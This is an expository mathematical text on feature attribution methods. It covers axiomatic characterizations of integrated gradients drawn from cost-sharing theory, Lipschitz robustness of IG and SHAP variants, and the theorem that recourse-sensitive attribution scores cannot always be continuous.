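In 1982 two papers independently proved that a short list of axioms leaves no other pricing rule: Billera and Heath's *Allocation of Shared Costs* and Mirman and Tauman's *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*. Unlike Shapley's proof, a proof for smooth functions has to deal with limits. For example,

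$$e^{x_1x_2} - 1 = x_1x_2 + \tfrac12(x_1x_2)^2 + \tfrac16(x_1x_2)^3 + \cdots$$

is an infinite sum, and additivity only covers finitely many terms. At a fixed input, a rule could share out every polynomial exactly as Aumann and Shapley do and share out this function differently, without violating linearity, completeness or the dummy axiom.

Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, give a proof that shows where the missing continuity comes from. They assume positivity: if the cost never falls when any quantity between 0 and $x$ rises, no price is negative. Suppose all the slopes of $f$ are smaller than $\varepsilon$ in size, and let $R(x) = x_1 + \dots + x_d$. Then $\varepsilon R + f$ and $\varepsilon R - f$ both have only positive slopes, so their prices can't be negative. By additivity,

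$$-\varepsilon P_i(R,x) \le P_i(f,x) \le \varepsilon P_i(R,x).$$

A function with small slopes therefore has small prices. If two functions have similar slopes, their difference has small slopes, so their prices are similar. Polynomials can approximate any smooth function and its slopes as closely as desired, so a price formula that holds for polynomials holds for all smooth functions.

The other axioms establish the formula for polynomials.

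| Axiom | Requirement | Use in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | The prices for a sum of costs are the sums of the prices | Splits polynomials into simpler ones |
| Rescaling | Changing from kilograms to tonnes changes prices only by the conversion factor | Removes the coefficients inside each power |
| Consistency | Goods that affect cost only through their total have the same price | Reduces several goods to one |
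| Positivity | Costs that never fall give no negative prices | Gives the formula for one good, and continuity |
| Cost sharing | Prices times quantities add up to the cost | Makes the average along the line uniform |

The cost $x_1x_2$ shows the method at work. It equals

$$\tfrac12\big[(x_1+x_2)^2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2\big].$$

The cost $(x_1+x_2)^2$ depends only on the total amount of the two goods, so consistency and cost sharing give each good a price of $x_1 + x_2$ per unit. In $x_1^2$ the first good has price $x_1$, and in $x_2^2$ it has price 0. Its price in $x_1x_2$ is therefore $\frac12(x_1 + x_2 - x_1) = x_2/2$, and its share of the cost is $x_1x_2/2$, the same as its IG score. Every polynomial can similarly be written as a combination of powers of weighted sums.

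#### Positivity near the input

Without cost sharing, the other four axioms allow any rule of the form

$$P_i(f,x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(tx)\,d\mu(t),$$

where $\mu$ is a non-negative measure that weights the points on the line from 0 to $x$. A uniform weight gives the Aumann–Shapley prices. Putting all the weight at $t = 1$ gives the marginal cost at $x$, which is the gradient.

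Samet and Tauman show that a stricter version of positivity leaves only the gradient, up to a constant factor. The stricter version requires non-negative prices whenever the cost is non-decreasing in a neighbourhood of $x$, whatever it does elsewhere. If $f$ is flat near $x$, then $f$ and $-f$ are both non-decreasing there, so neither can have a negative price. Their prices add up to zero, so both are zero. Any weight below $t = 1$ would give a non-zero price to some function that is flat near $x$, so all the weight must be at $t = 1$.

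Local positivity and completeness are incompatible even for a single feature. The model $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ is flat around $x = 2$, so local positivity and additivity give a score of 0 there, while completeness with baseline 0 requires a score of 1. This conflict involves only one input, so allowing less continuous scores can't resolve it.

### Paths and the uniqueness of integrated gradients

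A path method follows a path $\gamma(t)$ from the baseline to the input and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement produces:

$$\phi_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

Every path method is complete, because the changes along the path add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. IG uses the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. The baseline Shapley value averages the $d!$ path methods that move one feature at a time from its baseline value to its input value.

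Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proves that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. In the version relevant to IG, any method that satisfies additivity, completeness and the dummy axiom is an average over monotone paths, along which no feature moves back towards its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues cited this theorem to claim that path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. They also claimed that IG is the only path method that treats interchangeable features alike.

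*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) found that Friedman's theorem on cost sharing does not extend to neural networks. The theorem assumes that cost functions start at zero and never fall as quantities rise, and that cost shares are never negative. A neural network's output can rise or fall as its inputs increase, so attribution scores must be able to be positive or negative. Once negative scores are allowed, methods that use paths that double back can also satisfy the four axioms.

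Their counterexample is $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. Every monotone path between these points keeps $x_2 = 0$, where the output is always 0, so both scores are 0. A detour through $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ gives the scores $(1,-1)$, because the first feature raises the output by 1 from $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$ and the second lowers it by 1 from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$. These scores still add up to 0, and the method that uses this detour satisfies all four axioms, but no average over monotone paths can produce them.

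The repair adds an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no score is negative if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. The proof first uses this axiom to show that only the model's behaviour inside the box between baseline and input affects the scores. If two models agree in the box, their difference and its negative are both constant there, so neither can have a negative score, and by linearity the two models have the same scores. The slopes of a smooth model are bounded in the box, so adding a steep enough linear function $c \cdot x$ gives a model that never falls along these paths. The axiom then makes the new model's scores non-negative, as Friedman's theorem requires. Completeness and the dummy axiom fix the scores of the linear function, and subtracting them gives the result for the original model.

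Before IG existed, *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) used a similar condition, an axiom called conditional nonnegativity, in its uniqueness theorem.

#### Choosing the straight line

Lerma and Lucas show in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) that the straight-line method is not the only path method that satisfies symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable features be treated alike. The axiom applies only when two such features have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline, so a method can take the straight line in those cases and a curved path in all others. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and still recommend straight lines.

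Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Suitable changes of units turn any baseline into $(0,\dots,0)$ and any input that differs from it in every feature into $(1,\dots,1)$. Within each of these two points, all features have equal values, so symmetry requires the straight path between them, and the path stays straight when the units are changed back.

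Their four characterizations use different axioms in place of positivity, symmetry or both. All of them also assume linearity.

| Further axioms | How the proof reaches all functions | How it singles out IG |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, dummy, positivity, a single monotone path, symmetry, scale invariance | Positivity gives monotone paths | Symmetry and scale invariance make the path straight |
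| Completeness, positivity, scale invariance, proportionality | Positivity | If only the total of the features matters, scores are proportional to feature values |
| Completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | A feature with larger slopes gets a larger score per unit of change | The same comparison applies between different features |
| A rule for monomials, continuity of Taylor approximations | Scores of the approximating polynomials converge to the scores of the function | Each feature's share of a monomial is proportional to its exponent |

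Comparing a model with the constant model 0 shows that symmetric monotonicity includes a form of positivity. The last characterization covers only analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near each point. Its printed theorem leaves out linearity, but the paper's summary table includes it, and the step from monomials to polynomials needs it. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the monomial rule means that IG gives the first feature 100 times the credit of the second, whereas the Shapley value splits the credit equally.

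For ReLU networks, these results also require that the paths spend no time on the kinks, where the slopes don't exist. The straight-line path can violate this condition on a very simple model.

### The maximum of two features

Let $f(x_1,x_2) = \max(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. When $x_1 > x_2$, the first feature is larger all along the line from the baseline, so the partial derivatives are 1 and 0 and integrated gradients (IG) returns $(x_1, 0)$. When $x_2 > x_1$, it returns $(0, x_2)$. At $(1,1)$, IG is undefined because the whole line lies on the kink, where the gradient does not exist.

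For the baseline Shapley value, the output is $x_1$ when only the first feature is known, $x_2$ when only the second is known, and $\max(x_1,x_2)$ when both are. The scores are

$$\phi_1 = x_1 - \tfrac12\min(x_1,x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = x_2 - \tfrac12\min(x_1,x_2).$$

| Input | Output | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.999) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5005, 0.4995) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | undefined | (0.5, 0.5) |
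| (0.999, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.4995, 0.5005) |

Between the first and last inputs, the IG scores move 1,000 times as far as the input does, and the Shapley scores move exactly as far as the input. As the two inputs get closer, the ratio for IG grows without limit. Both methods are complete and linear, so those two properties cannot cause the jump in IG.

Lundstrom and colleagues use $|x_1 - x_2|$ to prove that IG can fail to be Lipschitz. With baseline $(0,0)$, the first feature's IG score is 1 at $(1, 0.999)$ and −1 at $(1, 1.001)$ (the paper swaps the two signs). The output is only 0.001 at both inputs, so the two features' large IG scores nearly cancel. The baseline Shapley scores at these inputs are $(0.001, 0)$ and $(0, 0.001)$, respectively.

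A jump can also make a feature's score fall when the feature rises. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$, IG gives all the credit to the smaller feature. Raising $x_1$ from 0.99 to 1.01 while $x_2 = 1$ raises the output from 0.99 to 1, but the first feature's score drops from 0.99 to 0. Its baseline Shapley score rises from 0.495 to 0.5. IG therefore violates what economists call demand monotonicity, which requires that a good's share of the cost not fall when its quantity rises. Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, show that among additive methods that satisfy the dummy axiom, scale invariance and demand monotonicity together characterize the random-order methods, which include the Shapley value. Replacing demand monotonicity with average-cost pricing of interchangeable goods leaves only the Aumann–Shapley method.

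#### Which axiom requires the jump

One might try to remove the jump by choosing a sensible value for IG at $(1,1)$. *Cost sharing* (Haimanko, 2001) studies how to extend Aumann–Shapley prices to functions with kinks. It proves that on piecewise-linear cost functions, exactly one rule satisfies cost sharing, additivity, consistency, rescaling and a monotonicity axiom that takes the role of positivity. Wherever the line from 0 to $x$ runs along a kink, this rule shifts the line slightly in a random direction and averages the resulting slopes. The shifts follow a Cauchy distribution. A sum of independent Cauchy variables is also Cauchy, and its scale is the sum of their scales, as consistency requires when several goods merge into one.

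For the maximum at $(1,1)$, the nudge favours each feature half the time, so the scores are $(½, ½)$. Away from the diagonal the nudge has no effect, and the larger feature still gets everything. The scores therefore go from $(1,0)$ through $(½,½)$ to $(0,1)$, and by Haimanko's theorem every rule that satisfies the five axioms does the same.

The baseline Shapley value avoids the jump by violating consistency. Suppose a bank's model uses only the total of salary and rental income, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, and an applicant has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, so the output is 1. Consistency requires equal credit for every unit of income, which gives scores of $(1/3, 2/3)$. IG returns the same scores. The Shapley value instead gives $(1/2, 1/2)$, because neither income alone raises the output above 0.

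Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Here the choice is between giving interchangeable units equal credit and keeping scores from jumping. Dropping completeness would not prevent jumps, because the gradient of the maximum also jumps from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$.

### Lipschitz bounds

The baseline Shapley value changes gradually whenever the model does. For an $L$-Lipschitz model, the drop in output from removing a single feature is $2L$-Lipschitz, as the discussion of removal-based methods showed. The same holds for every marginal contribution, which is also a difference of two outputs, and the score is a weighted average of marginal contributions. Hence

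$$|\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(y)| \le 2L\,\|x-y\|.$$

Each score changes at most twice as fast as the model can. The factor 2 is slightly too large, because the output with no known features doesn't depend on the input. That output appears in the average with weight $1/d$, which lowers the factor to $2 - 1/d$. For the maximum function, with $L = 1$ and $d = 2$, the bound is 1.5, and the fastest actual rate of change is about 1.12.

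IG needs a limit on curvature as well. Lundstrom and colleagues assume that the gradient is $H$-Lipschitz and that the partial derivative for feature $i$ never exceeds $M$ in size. Changing the input affects the IG score in two ways. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ changes, which moves the score by at most $M\|x-y\|$. The line also shifts, so the method averages slopes at different points. A fraction $t$ of the way along, the two lines are $t\|x-y\|$ apart, so the slopes there differ by at most $Ht\|x-y\|$. The average of $t$ between 0 and 1 is $1/2$, which gives

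$$|\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(y)| \le \Big(M + \frac{w_i H}{2}\Big)\|x-y\|,$$

where $w_i$ is the width of feature $i$'s range.

Rounding the kink in the maximum shows how the two bounds compare. Replace $\max(x_1,x_2)$ by

$$f_\beta(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \frac1\beta\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta(x_1-x_2)}\big),$$

which is smooth and approaches the maximum as $\beta$ grows. Its gradient is $\beta/2$-Lipschitz. For $\beta = 100$ on the unit square, the bound for IG is $1 + 25 = 26$, and the first score does change at a rate of about 18 near $(1,1)$. Doubling $\beta$ roughly doubles both numbers. The slopes stay bounded, so the baseline Shapley scores keep the bound of 1.5 for every $\beta$.

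Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the IG scores of such rounded models converge to those of the original network whenever the line's overlap with the network's kinks has zero length. This form of continuity in the model doesn't prevent the jump in scores between nearby inputs. Each rounded model has scores that vary continuously with the input, but their limit is discontinuous. The scores of $f_\beta$ converge to $(1,0)$ at $(1, 0.999)$ and to $(0,1)$ at $(0.999,1)$, and they equal $(½,½)$ at $(1,1)$ for every $\beta$.

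IG and the baseline Shapley value coincide on some models, so the Shapley value's better bound also applies to IG there. For $x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$, for instance, both methods give each feature half of the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* covers sums of one-feature functions and products in which no feature appears twice. Only one method satisfies the paper's axioms on that class, and the paper proves that this uniqueness fails outside it.

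### Filling in missing features from the data

Many versions of SHAP replace the single baseline with a distribution. Interventional scores are averages of baseline Shapley scores, so the bound $2L$ still applies. In the conditional version, the distribution of the missing features depends on the known ones, so it can change with the input.

Conditional SHAP can therefore jump even when the model is linear. Let $f(x_1,x_2) = x_2$. Suppose that $x_1$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that $x_2$, which can take any value between 0 and 1, averages $1/3$ when $x_1$ is below $1/2$ and $2/3$ when it is above. If $x_2$ is held at $1/2$ while $x_1$ crosses $1/2$, the expected output given $x_1$ alone jumps from $1/3$ to $2/3$. The first feature's score then jumps from $-1/12$ to $1/12$, and the second's drops from $1/12$ to $-1/12$, even though the model never uses $x_1$ and its output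 stays at $1/2$.

Lin and colleagues obtain a Lipschitz bound by ruling out such data. They assume that the outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$ and that the conditional distributions change by at most $M$ per unit of change in the known features, measured in total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. When the known features change, the expected output changes by at most $L$ per unit because the model receives different values, and by at most $2BM$ per unit because the missing features follow a different distribution. The Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores is then at most

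$$2\sqrt{d}\,(L + 2BM).$$

If the features are independent, $M = 0$ and the bound is the same as for the other versions. For two features with a joint normal distribution, unit variances and correlation $\rho$, their formula gives

$$M = \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1-\rho^2}}$$

for positive $\rho$. With $L = B = 1$, the term in brackets is 1 for uncorrelated features, 2.2 for a correlation of 0.5 and 11 for a correlation of 0.99. These are upper limits, and Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative in many cases.

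Conditional SHAP is more robust than interventional SHAP to changes in the model, because its scores depend only on the model's outputs at realistic inputs. A developer can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from interventional scores by changing its outputs only at unrealistic inputs, which leaves every real prediction the same. Conditional scores resist this manipulation, but if two features are always equal in the data, an auditor can't use them to determine which of the two the model uses.

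Lin and colleagues also tested whether lowering a model's Lipschitz constant makes its Shapley scores more stable in practice. They trained networks on wine-quality data and handwritten digits with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower the constant. With heavier penalties, the Shapley scores changed less when the inputs changed. On the wine data, this held for all three ways of filling in missing features.

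### What completeness leaves open

For every Lipschitz model, the baseline Shapley value is complete and Lipschitz in the input. It is also linear in the model, so completeness, linearity and input robustness are compatible. Any conflict between robustness and fidelity must therefore come from a fidelity requirement stronger than completeness and linearity.

For the maximum of two features, completeness and one further condition are enough to force a discontinuity. The condition is that a feature must score 0 if its slope is zero everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input, excluding the baseline itself. IG satisfies both conditions, so they are compatible. At $(1, 0.999)$ the second feature has zero slope along the line, so its score must be 0, and completeness gives the first feature a score of 1. At $(0.999, 1)$ the scores must be $(0, 1)$. Every method that meets both conditions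 therefore jumps at $(1,1)$. The baseline Shapley value avoids this jump because it also evaluates the model off the line, at $(0, 0.999)$, where the second feature determines the output.

A rejected applicant needs a different kind of fidelity, a score that points towards a change that would reverse the decision. For some models, no continuous attribution method can provide such a score.

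## Scores that tell people how to change a decision

A rejected applicant can read a vector of attribution scores as a direction to move in, changing each feature in proportion to its score and raising it if the score is positive or lowering it if the score is negative. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, study when following that direction gets people the result they want, a property they call recourse sensitivity. In this section, fidelity means recourse sensitivity, and robustness means that the scores are continuous in the input for a fixed model. Wherever continuity is impossible, a finite Lipschitz constant is impossible too.

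### What recourse sensitivity requires

An applicant with features $x$ can move to another input $y$ if $y$ is within a distance $\delta$ of $x$ and belongs to a set $C(x)$ of allowed changes. The distance limit reflects how much a person can change in a reasonable time. For example, few people can double their income in a year. The set $C(x)$ can rule out changes to features such as age, limit the applicant to changing at most $k$ features, or allow changes only in certain directions.

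A utility $u_f(x,y)$ measures what the applicant gains by moving from $x$ to $y$, and any utility of at least $\tau$ is enough. For someone who wants a positive decision, the utility is $f(y)$ and the threshold is 0. For someone who wants to raise a credit score by 50 points, the utility is $f(y) - f(x)$ and the threshold is 50. The inputs that are both reachable and good enough form the set

$$T(x) = \{\,y \in C(x) : \|y - x\| \le \delta,\; u_f(x,y) \ge \tau\,\}.$$

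A method is recourse sensitive if, for every $x$ with a non-empty $T(x)$, there is some $\alpha > 0$ for which $x + \alpha\,\phi(x)$ belongs to $T(x)$.

This is a permissive form of fidelity. If several directions work, the scores may point in any one of them. The scores may also have any length, so the applicant may have to find out separately how far to go. A score of zero is acceptable only if the applicant already has enough utility without moving, or if no allowed change would help.

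Counterfactual explanations satisfy the definition whenever a nearest alternative exists. Such an explanation presents an alternative input $x^{\text{cf}}$ with a good enough result, usually the nearest one, and the difference $\phi(x) = x^{\text{cf}} - x$ gives each feature a score. If the nearest alternative is within reach, $\alpha = 1$ leads to it. If it is out of reach, $T(x)$ is empty and any scores are acceptable. Recourse sensitivity alone is therefore easy to achieve.

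A recourse-sensitive method can give any score to people without recourse. This freedom makes an impossibility theorem stronger, but it also means the method could falsely encourage people who cannot change their predictions. Many companies can create the same problem when they comply with consumer protection rules by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) shows that these lists can highlight features that don't change the prediction when people act on them, and that some recipients cannot change their predictions at all.

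### The theorem

Let $\delta > 0$ and $\tau$ be any numbers, and let $C(x)$ impose no constraint, limit the number of features that can change, or permit a given set of directions. The theorem makes three further assumptions:

- The utility depends only on the two outputs, so $u_f(x,y) = \tilde u(f(x), f(y))$.
- There are outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ with $\tilde u(z_1, z_2) \ge \tau$ and $\tilde u(z_1, z_1) < \tau$.
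- The set of possible inputs contains a line segment longer than $\delta$, and people on the segment may move along it.

Then there is a continuous model $f$ for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

The condition on $z_1$ and $z_2$ excludes goals that nobody can reach and goals that everyone has already reached. The segment allows a model under which some people can reach the goal only by moving in one direction and others only by moving in the opposite direction.

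Every method fails on the same model. As Fokkema and colleagues point out, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to more general questions about a model but covers only complete and linear methods, so it excludes the counterfactual methods commonly used for recourse.

### The proof for a parabola

Let $f(x) = x^2$, and suppose that people want to raise the output by at least $\tau = 1$ and can move by at most $\delta = 2$. The best reachable point to the left of $x$ is $x - 2$ whenever moving left can help at all, and it raises the output by

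$$(x-2)^2 - x^2 = 4 - 4x.$$

This is at least 1 when $x \le 0.75$. By symmetry, moving right works when $x \ge -0.75$. Everyone has recourse in at least one direction, and people between −0.75 and 0.75 have it in both.

A recourse-sensitive score is negative below −0.75, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.75, where only moving right works. If the score is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in between, by the intermediate value theorem. But a person with a score of zero has no direction to follow, even though moving by 2 either way would be enough. Therefore, no continuous score is recourse sensitive on this model.

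The conflict depends on how far people can move. With $\delta = 0.5$, moving left works only for $x \le -0.75$ and moving right only for $x \ge 0.75$. People in between can't succeed, so the score may pass through zero there, and the gradient $2x$ is continuous and recourse sensitive. The conflict begins at $\delta = 1$, the smallest distance that lets the person at $x = 0$ succeed.

Smoothing the model does not help here, although it resolved the conflict for gradient matching. The parabola is already smooth, with a 2-Lipschitz gradient. The conflict arises because people must move left on one side and right on the other, which can happen with a gently curved model as well as a sharply curved one.

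#### From the parabola to other goals and more features

A parabola may not give a contradiction for every utility, so the general proof builds a model from the outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$. Take $\delta = 1$. The model equals $z_1$ for $|x| < 0.75$ and $z_2$ for $|x| > 0.875$, and is linear in between. From $x = 0.5$, moving left only reaches points with output $z_1$, which isn't enough, but a step of 0.5 to the right reaches $z_2$. The score at 0.5 must therefore be positive, and the score at −0.5 must be negative. A continuous score must again equal zero somewhere between these points. But zero isn't allowed there, because staying put gives $z_1$ when $z_2$ is within reach on at least one side.

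This construction needs a segment at least $1.75\delta$ long, but the theorem allows any segment longer than $\delta$. For shorter segments, the two rises can be moved closer to the ends. The inner plateau only has to extend more than $\delta/2$ to each side of the centre, and $z_2$ must still be within reach of the centre.

With several features, the model applies the same function to the position along the segment and ignores everything else. Rotate the inputs so that the segment lies along feature 1. A step of length $\delta$ in any direction changes $x_1$ by at most $\delta$, so every successful step must increase $x_1$ at $x_1 = 0.5$ and decrease it at $x_1 = -0.5$. The score of feature 1 therefore equals zero somewhere between these points. The other scores may be non-zero there, but moving along them changes neither $x_1$ nor the output.

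### A disc of rejected applicants

Fokkema and colleagues give a two-feature example in which the best-known recourse method jumps. The model $f(x) = \|x\| - 1$ rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1, and the rejected people want to get out. The nearest accepted point lies straight outward on the circle, so the counterfactual score is

$$\phi(x) = \frac{x}{\|x\|} - x \qquad \text{for } 0 < \|x\| < 1.$$

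At $(0.001, 0)$ the score is $(0.999, 0)$, and at $(-0.001, 0)$ it is $(-0.999, 0)$, so two people only 0.002 apart get opposite advice. At the centre, every point on the circle is equally near, and no choice among them makes the score continuous.

The jump is a property of this method. Whether another method can avoid it depends on $\delta$, as the paper's appendix shows for a closely related model.

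| Reach δ | Is a continuous, recourse-sensitive score possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Yes | People near the centre can't get out, so outward-pointing scores can shrink to zero there |
| From 1 to just below 2 | No | Everyone can get out, but people near the edge can't cross the whole disc |
| 2 or more | Yes | Everyone can get out in any direction, so all the scores can point the same way |

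The proof of the impossible case replaces the intermediate value theorem with a count of the full turns that the score's arrows make around a circle. The circle lies inside the disc, close enough to the edge that a person on it who walked straight towards the centre could not reach the other side. A recourse-sensitive score on that circle never points straight inward, so each arrow can swing to the outward direction without passing through the inward one. This keeps the number of turns the same, and outward arrows make one full turn, so the original arrows do too. On a tiny circle around the centre, however, continuous non-zero arrows are all nearly parallel and make no full turn. As the first circle shrinks to the tiny one, the number of turns can change only if an arrow vanishes, but no arrow may vanish because everyone inside the disc has recourse when $\delta \ge 1$.

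With $\delta \ge 2$, the continuous solution sends everyone in the same direction, even those for whom it is nearly the longest way out. This advice satisfies recourse sensitivity, which requires only that the applicant can succeed. A stricter condition that also required the shortest route would reintroduce the discontinuity.

### How four common methods fail

SmoothGrad returns $2x$ for the parabola at every noise level, because the noise averages out. This score is continuous, but it is zero at $x = 0$, so it fails whenever a person there has recourse, because it gives them no direction to move in.

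Integrated gradients (IG) fails on a much larger set. Fokkema and colleagues take $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$ with baseline 0 and people who want to divide the output by at least some factor. If the factor is $e$, success means $y^2 \ge x^2 + 1$, the same condition as for the parabola. With $\delta = 2$, moving left therefore works up to 0.75 and moving right works from −0.75. The IG score is

$$\phi(x) = e^{-x^2} - 1,$$

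which is negative everywhere except at 0. Everyone above 0.75 gets advice to move left and can succeed only by moving right. A reader who flips the sign, on the grounds that the goal is a lower output, has the same trouble with everyone below −0.75. Continuity forces a method to fail somewhere, but it doesn't force a failure along half the line. Most of IG's failure here comes from reading a comparison with the baseline as a direction.

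IG can be discontinuous, as it is on the maximum of two features, although the paper describes it as always continuous. In the paper's one-feature examples, the score equals $f(x) - f(x')$, so it is continuous whenever the model is.

For LIME and SHAP, Fokkema and colleagues built a toy model that classifies profile pictures by contrast. They made 53 greyscale pictures of a person against a background. The model's output is the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. It accepts a picture if the output is at least 5,961.34, a brightness difference of about 77 grey levels.

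In one rejected picture, darkening the background would have changed the decision, but each method gave all the pixels the same score. The gradient, SmoothGrad, IG and LIME with automatically chosen image regions gave zeros. LIME with hand-chosen regions gave a large positive score, and SHAP a tiny negative one. Uniform scores don't show how to increase the contrast, because brightening or darkening all the pixels equally leaves it unchanged. On another rejected picture, the gradient methods and LIME with automatically chosen regions did point towards more contrast.

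Because this model squares the contrast, its output is a parabola in a quantity that depends on many pixels, and the picture with flat scores corresponds to $x = 0$. For a picture where the two averages are almost equal, the gradient methods would produce a faint but correct pattern. The example proves that these methods can fail, but a toy set of 53 pictures can't show how often they fail on the models that lenders use.

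### When both properties are possible

Suppose people want a positive decision and face no constraints, and the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two accepted inputs contains only accepted inputs. If the model is continuous, every input has exactly one nearest accepted input, $P(x)$, and the score $P(x) - x$ is both continuous and recourse sensitive. The score is even 1-Lipschitz, by a standard property of projections onto convex sets.

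Linear models meet this condition. If a bank accepts applicants with $2x_1 + x_2 \ge 10$, an applicant at $(1,3)$ falls short by 5, and the smallest change that reaches the boundary is to add $(2,1)$, which gives $(3,4)$. For every rejected applicant, the smallest change is a multiple of $(2,1)$. Concave models also meet the condition, but few models used in practice are concave.

Which side of the boundary the model accepts matters as much as the boundary's shape. If a model accepts people inside the disc and rejects those outside, the accepted set is convex, and everyone outside can move toward the nearest point on the circle. The same circle causes a conflict if the model rejects the people inside instead. A convex accepted set is sufficient to avoid the conflict but not necessary, because a large enough $\delta$ also removes it for the rejected disc.

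#### Goals that depend on the starting point

When people want to improve on their present output, the set they aim for varies with $x$:

$$U(x) = \{\,y \in C(x) : u_f(x,y) \ge \tau\,\}.$$

Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest-point score is recourse sensitive if $U(x)$ is closed and varies continuously with $x$, meaning that it doesn't suddenly grow, shrink or shift. The score is also continuous on the set of inputs that have a unique nearest point.

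They propose a simpler test, which requires the utility to be continuous in both inputs and concave in $y$, on a closed and bounded set of inputs. These conditions don't quite guarantee that $U(x)$ varies continuously. For example, let the utility be $x(y - 0.5)$ for inputs between −1 and 1, with a threshold of 0. A person with $x$ just above 0 has to reach 0.5, while a person with $x$ just below 0 need not move, so the nearest-point score jumps from 0 to about 0.5. The guarantee holds if everyone must also have some option strictly above the threshold.

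Another of their examples shows that a continuous score can still give similar people very different advice. People want to double the output of $f(x) = e^{\|x\|}$, and the centre $x = 0$ is not a possible input. The nearest solution is always to move outward by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. This score is continuous only because the centre, where it would jump, is excluded. With two features, people at $(0.001,0)$ and $(-0.001,0)$ still get opposite advice. The same is true of such pairs however close they are to the centre, so the score has no finite Lipschitz constant.

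#### Changing one feature

For people who can change only one feature, Fokkema and colleagues characterize exactly which models allow both properties. With a single feature, let $L$ be the set of inputs from which moving left works, $R$ the set from which moving right works, and $O$ the set of people who are already satisfied. A continuous, recourse-sensitive score exists if and only if one can choose parts $\tilde L \subseteq L$, $\tilde R \subseteq R$ and $\tilde O \subseteq O$ such that

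- together they still cover everyone in $L$, $R$ and $O$;
- $\tilde L$ and $\tilde R$ are separated, so neither contains a point of the other or of its boundary;
- neither $\tilde L$ nor $\tilde R$ contains a point of $\tilde O$ or of its boundary.

If a suitable score exists, the three parts are $\tilde L$, the inputs in $L$ with negative scores, $\tilde R$, those in $R$ with positive scores, and $\tilde O$, those in $O$ with zero scores. Continuity keeps them apart, because a limit of negative scores can't be positive. Conversely, given three such parts, one can surround $\tilde L$ and $\tilde R$ with open sets that touch neither each other nor $\tilde O$, and define a score that is negative around $\tilde L$, positive around $\tilde R$ and approaches zero at the edges of these sets.

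We usually have little freedom in choosing the parts. If nobody starts out satisfied, we must include each unbroken interval of $L$ or $R$ whole or leave it out, since cutting it would leave two pieces that touch. We must leave out any interval of $L$ that lies strictly inside an interval of $R$, and people there go right. The only choice concerns intervals that appear in both sets. For the parabola with $\delta = 2$, $L$ and $R$ are single intervals that overlap, and neither contains the other. We must include both whole, so they can't be separated.

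With $d$ features there are $2d$ sets, one for raising and one for lowering each feature, and the parts chosen from them must all be separated from one another. At inputs where people need a change, only one feature may move, so the score can have only one non-zero entry. Advice can't shift gradually from "earn more" to "borrow less", because the income score has to reach zero before the debt score can become non-zero.

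Under this constraint, convexity no longer gives that guarantee. If the model accepts people inside the disc and those outside can change only one feature, someone just to the right of the disc has to lower $x_1$, and someone just above it has to lower $x_2$. Between them, at $(0.8, 0.8)$, lowering either feature by 0.2 is enough. Everyone along a path from the right to the top that stays close to the circle has recourse, but a continuous score must be zero somewhere on that path. Fokkema and colleagues show that no continuous score works here for any $\delta > 0$. Linear models avoid this problem because people can always change the feature with the largest weight.

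### People close to the bad points

One reply to the theorem is that it does not matter in practice because the inputs where scores fail are rare. The gradient of the parabola fails at a single input. For a fixed set of accepted inputs, nearest-point scores jump only at inputs where two or more accepted inputs are tied for nearest, and a 1945 result by Erdős implies that the set of such inputs has measure zero. If applicants' features follow a continuous distribution, the probability that an applicant falls in this set is zero.

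Fokkema and colleagues answer that people near any jump can find someone very similar to themselves with a very different explanation. In extreme cases, everyone is close to a jump.

How many people this affects depends on the shape of the rejection region. If rejected applicants are spread evenly over the disc, 1 percent of them are within 0.1 of the centre. If the model instead rejects a strip, $|x_1| < 1$, and ignores the other features, the nearest accepted point switches sides everywhere on $x_1 = 0$. With the same even spread, 10 percent of rejected applicants are then within 0.1 of a switch, however many features there are. The jumps have measure zero in both cases, so we can't infer from that how many applicants are near one.

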